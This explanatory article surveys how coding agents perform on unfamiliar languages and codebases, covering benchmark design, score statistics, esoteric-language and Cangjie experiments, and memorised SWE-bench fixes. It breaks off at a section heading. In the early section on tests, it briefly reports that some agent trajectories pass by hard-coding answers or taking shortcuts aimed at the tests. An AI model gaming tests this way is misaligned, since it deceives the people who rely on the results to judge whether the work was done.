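# Robustness of coding agents outside their training distribution

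## What it means for a coding agent to leave its training distribution

A coding agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness, that lets it read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. The harness supplies the model's instructions, its tools and the loop in which it works. People run models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. A coding agent's robustness is how much of its ability it keeps when the work no longer resembles what its developers trained it on.

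A model's training distribution is the set of situations it was trained on, weighted by how often each occurred. A situation is out of distribution to the degree that it was rare or absent in training. Python is common in the training data of every current model, a company's private configuration language is probably rare or absent, and many cases fall in between. Outsiders mostly have to infer which situations are out of distribution, because the developers of the strongest models do not publish what they trained on.

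Coding agents that score about the same on standard tests can perform very differently on other tasks. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) compared six agents whose published scores on a popular bug-fixing benchmark were within 6.6 percentage points of one another. On four rare programming languages, their scores ranged from 11 percent to nearly 100 percent.

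### Following one bug fix

Suppose a user reports that a Python library crashes when it tries to parse an empty date. The harness starts a conversation with standing instructions (which tools exist, how to call them, when to stop) and the bug report. The model reads this and writes a tool call, which is structured text requesting an action from the harness. Here, the action is to search the repository for the date parser. The call has to fit the tool schema, which defines the tool's name and the arguments it accepts. If the model writes "path" where the schema requires "file_path", the call fails.

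The harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the longer conversation and writes its next call. It opens the file, writes a short script that reproduces the crash, changes three lines and runs the tests. One test fails, so the harness adds the error message to the conversation and the model tries again.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe this loop formally. At step k the model receives a context C_k, which holds all the messages so far, and generates a response G_k, and the environment returns a result R_k. The trajectory, the full record of the run, is the opening context followed by G_1, R_1, G_2, R_2 and so on to the last step. Every result is part of the input to every later step, so an error message that the model misreads at step 3 is still in the context at step 40.

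The agent sees less than a human developer does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent works through shell commands in a sealed container with no internet connection. It sees only printed output, error messages, file listings, test logs and the record of its own changes.

Tests determine whether the agent has succeeded. Those that failed before the fix must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass. Most of the numbers in this field are resolve rates, meaning the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes all the required tests. A resolve rate is not quite the same as the share of bugs properly fixed. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a coding model, warns that some trajectories pass by hard-coding an answer or taking a shortcut aimed at the tests.

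### The standard benchmarks

SWE-bench tests coding agents on this kind of bug fix. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes each task as a real bug report from the code-hosting site GitHub, the repository it belongs to, and a reference fix that passes the repository's tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators kept because the problems were well specified and the tests could evaluate fixes reliably. All of them come from widely used Python projects, which are about as familiar to a language model as any software.

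SWE-bench Verified also barely distinguishes the best agents anymore. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 254 SWE-bench submissions in *Coding Agents Have Converged* and found that the top two on Verified each resolve 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so their results differ only on the other 164. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a newer benchmark of unfamiliar codebases, cites a 2026 post in which OpenAI explains why it no longer evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified.

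SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor for tasks its title calls long-horizon, meaning they take many dependent steps. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a second version, whose title describes it as cleaner and harder to game.

Terminal-Bench tests a broader range of work. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, each task comes with a written instruction, a sandboxed terminal, a test script and a reference solution. The agent succeeds if it leaves the environment in a state that passes the script, which may mean installing a tool, reading logs or repairing a configuration. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks across software engineering, security, machine learning and system administration. The six agents that score within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified are spread across 33.3 points on Terminal-Bench. Scores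 from different versions are not comparable, and *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026) already uses a version 4.0 with 66 tasks.

### What each stage of training can make familiar

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of prose and public code. It becomes familiar with programming languages, common libraries and the conventions of popular repositories roughly in proportion to how much of each the collection contains. Many developers now add a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and agent training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens (word fragments) of long documents and agent-style data, and notes that technical reports rarely explain how developers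 build or filter that data. A model may therefore have trained on many agent runs before its agent training officially begins.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model imitates example outputs, which for a coding agent are usually successful trajectories. *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model, was fine-tuned on trajectories of online research, repository work and terminal work. Some of the repository data came from environments where the code could run, and some taught the model to understand a repository and find the right file without running anything. This kind of training familiarizes the model with the tool formats and the routine of searching, editing and testing in the harness used to record the runs. *ZGCM-1* also reports that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model worse at following instructions and constraints, and that mixing in general examples helped.

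In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe in which the model tries the same task several times, each attempt gets a score at the end (often just success or failure), and training makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. The model becomes familiar with that kind of task and with whatever its tests reward. The set of training tasks can be very small; the RL experiment on SWE-bench in *What Broke & Why* used about 280. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes treating the harness as part of the training distribution too. The team varied it during RL so that the model would not depend on one tool protocol or one way of laying out the context.

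A deployed agent can then meet something unfamiliar in at least six respects:

- the programming language
- the codebase, even in a language the model knows well
- the tool format, for instance an edit tool that wants line numbers when training used one that wants the text to replace
- the harness as a whole, with its instructions, its limits and its way of trimming long conversations
- the kind of task, such as writing tests after training on bug fixes
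- the stakes or setting, such as a live database where training had a disposable container

Each of these six kinds of shift divides further. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) splits what might loosely be called "a different codebase" into differences in developer, time period, identifier names and syntactic structure. Real deployments mix the six kinds freely, so an experiment meant to explain a failure has to change one and hold the others fixed.

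### Measuring the loss

The obvious measure of robustness is the drop in score from the familiar condition to the unfamiliar one, in percentage points. The alternative is the retained share, which is the unfamiliar score divided by the familiar one. The two measures can rank agents differently.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Drop | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 87.5% |
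| Agent B | 40% | 32% | 8 points | 80% |

Agent B has the smaller drop, but agent A has the larger retained share, so the two measures disagree about which agent is steadier. The drop measures how many more tasks in a hundred will fail, but it favors weak agents, since an agent that starts at 5 percent cannot drop by 10 points. The retained share corrects for that, but it is unreliable when the familiar score is low, because one or two lucky tasks can then change it a lot. Either number is safest to read alongside the two scores it came from.

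Noise in those scores also affects both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that "one run is one draw", and scores vary between runs more than most leaderboards show. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two harnesses and at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are). They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across its ten runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware still vary. Runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text.

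The model DeepSWE-preview resolved an average of 34.4 percent of tasks in one harness, but that average doesn't show how much its results varied between attempts. The model had a 52.9 percent chance of resolving a task at least once in five attempts, and a 15.5 percent chance of resolving it all five times.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis from the same experiment, which estimates that it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. These figures come from open-weight models on one benchmark and may not carry over to other agents. The six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested, most of them closed commercial models,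 gave much more repeatable results on rare languages. Across three sessions, no agent's count in any language changed by more than 2 problems out of 80.

Scores are uncertain both because runs vary and because 80 problems are a small sample of all the problems one might have posed. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses the sampling uncertainty as a range, calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated experiments. If an agent solves 64 of 80 problems, or 80 percent, the textbook approximation takes the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 80, which is about 4.5 points, and extends 1.96 times that distance either way, giving roughly 71 to 89 percent. Sharma and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent, and get 70.0 to 87.3 percent. This interval is also approximate, because the formula treats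 the problems as independent and their agents could reuse code from earlier problems on later ones.

A drop in score carries the uncertainty of both scores being compared. If agent A faced 80 problems in each condition and solved 64 and then 56, the same arithmetic gives a range from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 3. Using the same problems in both conditions and comparing the results pair by pair usually narrows this range, as does running each problem several times. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 runs per task in each condition and an interval calculated for the difference itself. Its averages cover only 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, so they are weak evidence of what the results would have been on other bugs.

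### Unfamiliar, or simply hard?

An agent that does badly in an unfamiliar programming language may be failing because the language is unfamiliar or because the problems are hard. Its score alone doesn't show which, so a study needs a control. The cleanest control is the same problem in a familiar form.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on the same 80 short programming exercises in common and rare languages. The exercises range from adding two integers to counting inversions in a list. The models reported solved 98.8 to 100 percent of them in Python and JavaScript, so the exercises were clearly not too hard in themselves. No model scored above 11.2 percent in any of the five rare languages, under any prompting method. These models were answering prompts, with at most a few rounds of error messages, and were not agents with a workspace.

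Low scores in languages such as Brainfuck reflect both the models' unfamiliarity with the language and the awkwardness of the language itself, in proportions that no experiment has yet separated. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands and no variables, and a program in it must read and print numbers digit by digit. Even someone with twenty years of Brainfuck experience would work faster in Python. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone does not explain scores this low, because models now solve olympiad mathematics and remain accurate in Rust and other languages with less public code than Python. The mathematics result concerns hard problems rather than hard languages. The Rust comparison is more relevant, although Rust was designed to be usable, whereas Brainfuck was deliberately made hard to use. Sharma and Chopra say the missing experiment is one that uses an invented mini-language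 of matched complexity, which some models see often in training and others seldom.

Another control is to rewrite the code in the same language without changing its behavior. The variants in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* target a median of about 7 percent of the source lines and keep the bug the same. This comes closer to changing only how familiar the code is to the agent, although rewritten code can also be harder to read.

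### An explanation that arrives too late

A more basic objection is that it is hard to say what lies outside a model's training distribution. Language models combine things that never appeared together in training, as when they write a sonnet about a compiler error or a web server in the style of a 1970s manual. If the distribution includes both the training data and anything a model can assemble from it, an observer can attribute any failure to leaving the distribution, and no evidence could count against that claim. A simpler explanation is also often possible, which is that the model lacked information its user took for granted.

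The objection is right about the habit it describes, but the concept is still usable if a study defines the unfamiliar condition before looking at the scores, by a rule that doesn't depend on them. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model in one environment and tested it in three others, so we know which environments were new to it at that stage, though pretraining may well have included text about all four. Sharma and Chopra could not inspect the training data of closed models, so they counted public GitHub repositories by topic label instead. They found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like stage plays. These are undercounts because labels are optional, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if many repositories were missed. To address the missing-information explanation, they included full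 documentation of the language in each prompt, and one of them used that documentation and an interpreter to write working solutions to most of the problems.

Sharma and colleagues use repository counts to identify languages that are unfamiliar in an operational sense, relative to mainstream ones. They do not claim that the models had never seen these languages. Their measure still supports a testable prediction that agents will do poorly in the rare languages. That prediction failed for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which solved 319 of 320 problems in these languages when it had a harness and an interpreter.

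## Programming languages the agent has hardly seen

Sharma and colleagues tested six agents, including GPT-5.4, on those 320 problems, which are the 80 exercises from EsoLang-Bench repeated in four languages. The exercises are divided into four groups of 20, from easy to very hard. The other five agents' performance ranged from good to very poor.

The languages include Brainfuck and Shakespeare, both mentioned earlier. In Shakespeare, the play's characters are the variables, and each adjective doubles a noun's value, so a cat is worth 1, a big cat 2 and a big big cat 4. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the interpreter moves through in four directions, so inserting one character can change its path. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, so they look like an empty page.

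### Six agents and 320 problems

Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in a fixed order in one session, and its files carried over from one problem to the next. Its instructions included a reference card with the language's commands, a few standard idioms and common mistakes. It could run programs in a local interpreter any number of times, on its own test inputs.

The agent could submit up to three times for each problem, and a submission had to pass all six tests to succeed. The agent could not see the tests, but it learned how many each submission passed. It could not return to a finished problem.

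The table gives the number solved out of 80 in each language, beside each agent's published score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Harness | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | Codex | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
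| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The agents' scores span 88.4 points on the rare languages and 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and their order changes too. Kimi K2.5 beats GPT-5.4 mini by almost four points at fixing Python bugs, yet it solves only about a third as many of the rare-language problems. It also scores 83.9 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, which is within a point of the best of the six agents, so skill at hard problems in a familiar language evidently did not carry over to the rare ones.

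In Sharma and Chopra's earlier Python runs, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 exercises and Kimi K2.5 solved 79. GPT-5.4 therefore retained 99.7 percent of its Python score and Kimi K2.5 about 11 percent, although the Python runs used plain prompts and no harness.

### The same models without a workspace

Most of GPT-5.4's success depended on having tools. Sharma and Chopra also gave the two models the same exercises as prompts, with documentation but no tools. The prompting method that gave the most help fed the interpreter's output back to the model for up to five rounds. That feedback included the inputs and expected outputs of all six tests, which the agents in the later experiment never saw. The table compares the best result from any prompting method with the result as an agent.

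| Solved out of 80 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompts only | 0 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, as an agent | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.5, prompts only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5, as an agent | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and Chopra tried several methods that relied on prompts alone, and none made much difference. Three solved examples added 0.8 points on average. A second model acting as critic added nothing measurable, and letting GPT-5.4 try each problem eight times raised its average from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. The models solved problems only in the easiest group. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, reported a similar result on four other languages (Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815). With documentation and a few examples, models wrote some correct code, but far less than in common languages.

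The exact prompt-only figures for GPT-5.4 may be wrong. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Sharma and Chopra reported that an older model, GPT-5.2, solved 9 problems in Befunge-98 and 5 in Brainfuck. The May revision gives the same two counts for GPT-5.4. Both models could have gotten the same results, but that would be surprising.

The March version also tested agents. On the benchmark's website, Sharma and Chopra report that Codex with GPT-5.2 solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems (13.8 percent), and that agents did roughly twice as well as prompting. In the study published that June, Codex with GPT-5.4 solved 79. Both the model and the test procedure had changed, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

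Whitespace is the clearest example of how a workspace can help an agent. Every model scored zero on it when answering prompts, even when told to output nothing visible. Sharma and Chopra found that the models kept adding English introductions and formatting marks. They attribute the failures to the interpreter rejecting visible characters, but elsewhere in the paper they say that Whitespace ignores them. Either way, an English introduction would ruin the program, because the spaces between the words would run as instructions. An agent can avoid the problem by writing a script that produces the exact characters, as Opus 4.6 did with an 84-line Python tool before attempting its first Whitespace problem.

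### A program that writes the program

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents wrote Python programs that printed programs in the unfamiliar language, though nothing in their instructions told them to. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. The agent runs the printed program in the local interpreter. If the output is wrong, it corrects the Python and prints the program again instead of editing the generated code directly.

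In its Brainfuck session, Opus 4.6 solved the first three problems with handwritten programs of 102, 5 and 115 bytes. The fourth problem was to read two integers and print their sum, and the published tests include −3 and 10, −50 and −25, and 999 and 1. A handwritten program of 1,884 bytes failed. Opus then wrote a Python library and used it to generate a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests.

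Adding two numbers takes that much code because Brainfuck has so few features. A program reads input one character at a time as character codes, so it reads the digit 7 as 55. A memory cell holds values from 0 to 255 and then wraps around to 0, so it can't store a negative number or a sum like 300. The program that worked stored each decimal digit in its own cell and the sign in another. It could then add digit by digit and carry, as in addition by hand.

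Errors arise from keeping track of all those cells by hand. The Brainfuck passage `[->+<]` moves a value from one cell to the next. While the current cell is above zero, the program subtracts one, steps right, adds one and steps back. Neither cell has a name, and the passage works only if the pointer starts on the right cell. If the programmer later stores a sign between those two cells, the passage must become `[->>+<<]`, and every other passage that crosses the gap needs the same change.

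In the Python version, cells have names. The generator that GPT-5.4 wrote for this problem keeps a list of cell names and positions, and records the pointer's current position. When the model writes `move_to("carry")`, the Python code calculates the distance, prints that many `>` or `<` characters and updates the pointer's position, so the model can work on the addition without tracking positions itself. To rearrange the memory, the model changes the list and runs the generator again.

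Sharma and colleagues give two accounts of the failed attempt. In one, Opus wrote the program by hand. In the other, which they attribute to a separate session with looser rules, Opus went straight to a Python generator, scored two out of six because of overflow and missing signs, and then rewrote it. The successful program is 24,500 bytes long in both accounts, so the two may describe the same session. In both, the version that passed came from a generator that handled digits and signs properly.

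Opus reused the library for the rest of the session. In the transcript with looser rules, it built a least-common-multiple program from division, multiplication and the greatest-common-divisor routine it had written for an earlier problem. To check whether one string was a rotation of another, it tried each rotation in turn because it already had the parts for that, rather than using the textbook method, which needs a substring search. In another run, Opus solved thirteen of the hardest Brainfuck problems, all with generated code.

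### Taking the generator away

To measure how much the generators contributed, Sharma and colleagues made the two best agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Both also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98. The gap between the two agents in Brainfuck shrank from 15 problems to 2, so most of GPT-5.4's lead in that language seems to come from building better generators. Its 29 solved problems are still well above the 5 that the same model solved from prompts alone.

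Writing generators in a familiar language helped the agents, and it mattered little whether that language was Python. When they had to use JavaScript instead, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. Opus was somewhat less effective in Rust, where it solved 55 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

To enforce the ban on generators, Sharma and colleagues removed the agents' access to the shell, the command line through which they would normally run scripts. An agent without a shell can't write a script that checks a program against fifty inputs, for example. Some of the loss may come from the missing shell. A cleaner experiment would leave the shell in place and reject generated code at submission.

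On the project's website, Sharma and colleagues say that the ban barely affected the other two languages, Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents solved problems in them without building a generator. This seems to conflict with their paper, which describes an 84-line Whitespace tool. The explanation is more plausible for Shakespeare, because its programs are made of English sentences that a model can write directly. The evidence that generators cause the high scores comes from Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to those two.

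### Advice, working code and feedback

Perhaps the weaker agents never thought of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini to write one, giving them written guidance condensed from Opus 4.6's approach. The Brainfuck version told the agent to treat Python as a compiler, listed the functions a helper library should have, recommended storing numbers as separate digits, and warned about zero, negative numbers and missing line endings.

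In a second condition, the agents got the guidance plus a small library of working Python code. Most of the code came from Opus's sessions, and one piece came from GPT-5.4. The library contained no solutions to the benchmark problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With advice and code |
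|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice barely helped any of the agents. With the code, Sonnet rose from 12 to 64 in Brainfuck, level with Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53. So those two agents could use the strategy once someone else had built the difficult parts, but knowing about it was not enough for them to build those parts themselves. The session logs are consistent with this, since agents that received the advice usually tried to follow it. But they wrote generators that produced faulty code, skipped the awkward test cases, or went back to patching the output by hand.

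Haiku solved almost nothing, even though it had the idea and the code. Combining ready-made pieces into a working program is a separate skill, which Haiku seems to have lacked here.

The library grew out of sessions on the same 80 problems, so its functions for reading, adding and printing numbers suit exactly what the benchmark requires. A library built from different exercises would be a harder test, and probably a better guide to how an agent would handle a company's internal tools.

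The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The Brainfuck library contained code for building generators, but the code supplied for Befunge-98 was only a simulator, a program that runs Befunge-98 code. The agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter that did this, yet GPT-5.4 mini went from 11 solved problems to 64. The simulator may have helped because the agent could read it, modify it and call it from its own test scripts, but no experiment has tested that. The gain shows that working code was useful, but not that GPT-5.4 mini had been missing a generator.

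Sharma and colleagues also varied how much feedback the agents could get by allowing 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited interpreter runs per problem. Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose. Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout. Error messages are useful to an agent that can work out what caused them, but in the logs of weaker runs, agents edited the code over and over, tested a single example and then submitted.

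Opus, the better agent, solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used. Once Opus had a working library, each new problem took fewer tokens.

### What else could explain the spread

The six agents differ in several ways at once, including the model, the harness and the amount of reasoning allowed. The harness is the easiest of these to rule out as the main cause. All three Claude models ran in Claude Code, and Opus solved 64 Brainfuck problems where Haiku solved 4. Sharma and colleagues also moved Opus and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and neither lost more than two problems in either language. (Other agents lose far more when their harness changes, for reasons that have to do with how they were trained.)

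GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 mini at medium, so the gap between their results reflects both the model and how much reasoning the setting allowed before acting.

It is also unclear which Kimi model was tested. The results list Kimi K2.5, but the technical settings name "kimi-k2-thinking", an older model. This affects the headline number because Kimi is at the bottom of the table. Without Kimi, the spread on the rare languages shrinks from 88.4 to 75.0 points, while the spread on SWE-bench Verified stays at 6.6.

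The six agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified stay close together even without the tasks that all of the ten best submissions fail. There are 51 such tasks out of 500, which gives some support to a more general objection, that the benchmark makes agents look alike because they are all close to the highest score anyone can get. But if we drop those tasks and assume that none of the six agents solved any of them, the scores still range only from about 81 to 89 percent.

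Odds compare agents more fairly than percentages near a ceiling, where percentages compress differences. An agent's odds are the number of problems it solved divided by the number it failed. Opus's odds are about 1.3 times Kimi's on the remaining SWE-bench tasks and about 52 times Kimi's on the rare languages, where Opus solved 278 problems and failed 42, while Kimi solved 36 and failed 284. The ceiling therefore explains very little of the difference.

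It is less certain that unfamiliarity explains the rest. The six agents rank in almost the same order on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as on the rare languages, except that Sonnet swaps places with GPT-5.4 mini, and Haiku with Kimi. Both tests reward an agent that can experiment, read the results and build on them. The rare-language scores may partly measure that general skill, which agents need much more when the language is unfamiliar.

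Some of these languages are much rarer than others, but rarity predicts the scores poorly. Sharma and colleagues counted files in a public code collection and found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. Befunge-98 and Whitespace were about ten times rarer than Brainfuck, and Shakespeare was about a hundred times rarer. Yet every agent with a single best language did best in Whitespace, and Opus did better in Shakespeare than in Brainfuck.

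The prompt-only results have the same problem. Sharma and Chopra argue that models make logic errors in the better-documented languages and syntax errors in the rarest. But they place Befunge-98, with 86 GitHub repositories, in the better-documented group and Whitespace, with 125, among the rarest. How a language works seems to matter at least as much as how often a model has seen it.

These languages do appear online, and Sharma and Chopra publish the six tests with the dataset, though the agents could not see them during a session. GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to have trained on the tests, because it came out in March 2026, the same month as the first version of the benchmark. Models released since the summer might have. To address this, Sharma and Chopra scheduled a refresh for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 new private problems and a rerun of every model. The old problems are of little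 further use for measuring the best agents, because a newer model could beat GPT-5.4 by only one problem.

### Learning a practical language from its manual

Sharma and colleagues use Brainfuck as a stand-in for the internal languages and configuration formats that companies rely on, which rarely appear in public code. Brainfuck is awkward to program in as well as rare, so a new language designed for everyday use would be a better stand-in.

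*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies Cangjie, a general-purpose language that coding agents have hardly seen and that Huawei first released in June 2024. Cangjie is statically typed, which means that its compiler checks what kind of value each part of a program handles and won't build the program if anything doesn't fit. The paper's benchmark, Cangjie-bench, has 155 tasks that involve writing a function from a description, 165 that involve translating code from Java and 32 that involve fixing a bug.

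They also built ILA-agent (inference-time language acquisition), a harness in which a model learns the language while it works. The model can browse the manual's table of contents, open a section, search by meaning and look up a particular type. It can also run pieces of code and submit a full solution to a set of public tests. It has 15 turns per task, and a separate set of private tests determines the score.

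Shen and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of using the manual. These are the shares of function-writing tasks that each model solved.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| One search of the manual | 40.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% |
| Up to five rounds of searching | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| ILA-agent | 63.2% | 73.5% | 81.9% |

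The tasks come from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that current models solve almost without error, so low scores without the manual mostly reflect the new language, Cangjie. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45 percent without the manual, either because it had seen some Cangjie in training or because it guessed well from similar languages. A language stops being unfamiliar once new training data includes it.

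Being able to run code made a large difference here too. When Shen and colleagues removed the tools for running and submitting code, Qwen3-Max dropped from 73.5 to 53.5 percent, about the same score it got with repeated searching alone. Removing semantic search lowered the score just as much. Removing the tools for browsing the manual lowered it by about 8 points, which is close to what chance could produce with 155 tasks.

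Part of ILA-agent's advantage would probably appear in any language because, unlike the simpler methods, it can check a solution against public tests before submitting it. The main obstacle was writing Cangjie well enough for the code to compile. For all three models, roughly three quarters of the functions ILA-agent still got wrong did not compile.

The models also adapted their approach to the task. Qwen3-Max usually read the manual before running code when it was writing something new, but when fixing a bug it often ran the broken program first and used the error message to decide what to look up. The models needed the manual least when fixing bugs, since the broken program is itself an example of correct Cangjie grammar. Without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 56 percent of the bugs but translated none of the Java programs.

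Training a model on Cangjie in advance is the obvious alternative. Shen and colleagues included in their comparison a small open model, with 7 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained to translate Java into Cangjie. About 85 percent of its translations compiled, more than any of the three large models achieved with ILA-agent, but only 61 percent were correct, compared with 64 to 76 percent for the large models. This shows that a model can learn a language's grammar well and still translate programs incorrectly. Because the specialist is so much smaller, the comparison doesn't show whether training or reading the manual works better for a model of a given size.

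Cangjie and the four stranger languages all came with accurate documentation and a working compiler or interpreter. Shen and colleagues note that their method depends on this. A company's internal language may have an outdated manual and error messages that only its author understands, which would give an agent much less to learn from.

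## Familiar languages, unfamiliar codebases

A company's internal code can be unfamiliar to an agent even if all of it is in Python. The agent's training data covers the language and the common libraries, but not this repository, its names or the business rules behind it. The agent could score lower here for three reasons. It may have relied on memorized code from the popular repositories that benchmarks use. It may have relied on surface cues, such as conventional names and layouts, that the new code lacks. Or it may lack knowledge that the project's developers have, such as how a tax authority's service works or which units a simulation uses.

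Researchers can test whether a model relies on memory by asking it for a fix without showing it the repository. They can test whether it relies on surface cues by rewriting the code so that it looks different but behaves the same. To test whether it lacks knowledge, they can supply that knowledge and see whether its score rises.

### Remembered bug fixes

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI explained that it had abandoned the benchmark partly because models had seen the answers. An early sign of this involved a task from the web framework Django, whose hidden tests need a new parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added the parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost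 impossible.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the reference fix and had 15 turns per task to try different ways of eliciting details of the task. A judge model rated how much information each answer contained beyond what was in the prompt. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned details of the task description and the exact change to a username-checking pattern, including the line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word.

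These examples show that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many. An interrogator that has the answer may also reveal part of it. OpenAI used another judge to check for this in the worst cases.

For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts divided each bug report into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, from the general to the specific. The model could not see the repository. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer contained correct details that were not in the prompt. Every model tested gave such details on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and each produced parts of the actual fix or details of the tests on more than 18 percent.

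The 18 percent is the safer estimate of how many answers the models had memorized. The 65 percent also includes answers that only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well could often work out from the bug report. Still, that knowledge also raises the benchmark score, and it doesn't help in a company's private repository.

Flawed tests give an advantage to agents that remember the fixes. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent, or about 82 tasks. In one, the bug report asks for a code-analysis tool to read type hints, but the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the report never mentions. An agent that fixes the problem without using that name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the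 whole benchmark, so an agent with no memory of the fixes would struggle to score much above 84 percent.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to Scale Labs, its public tasks come from code under strong copyleft licenses, which may deter companies from training on it, and its private tasks come from startups' code. When OpenAI probed models for the benchmark's fixes, none reproduced a complete one. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Better agents probably explain much of that rise, but growing familiarity with the tasks could have contributed.

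### Disguising the repository

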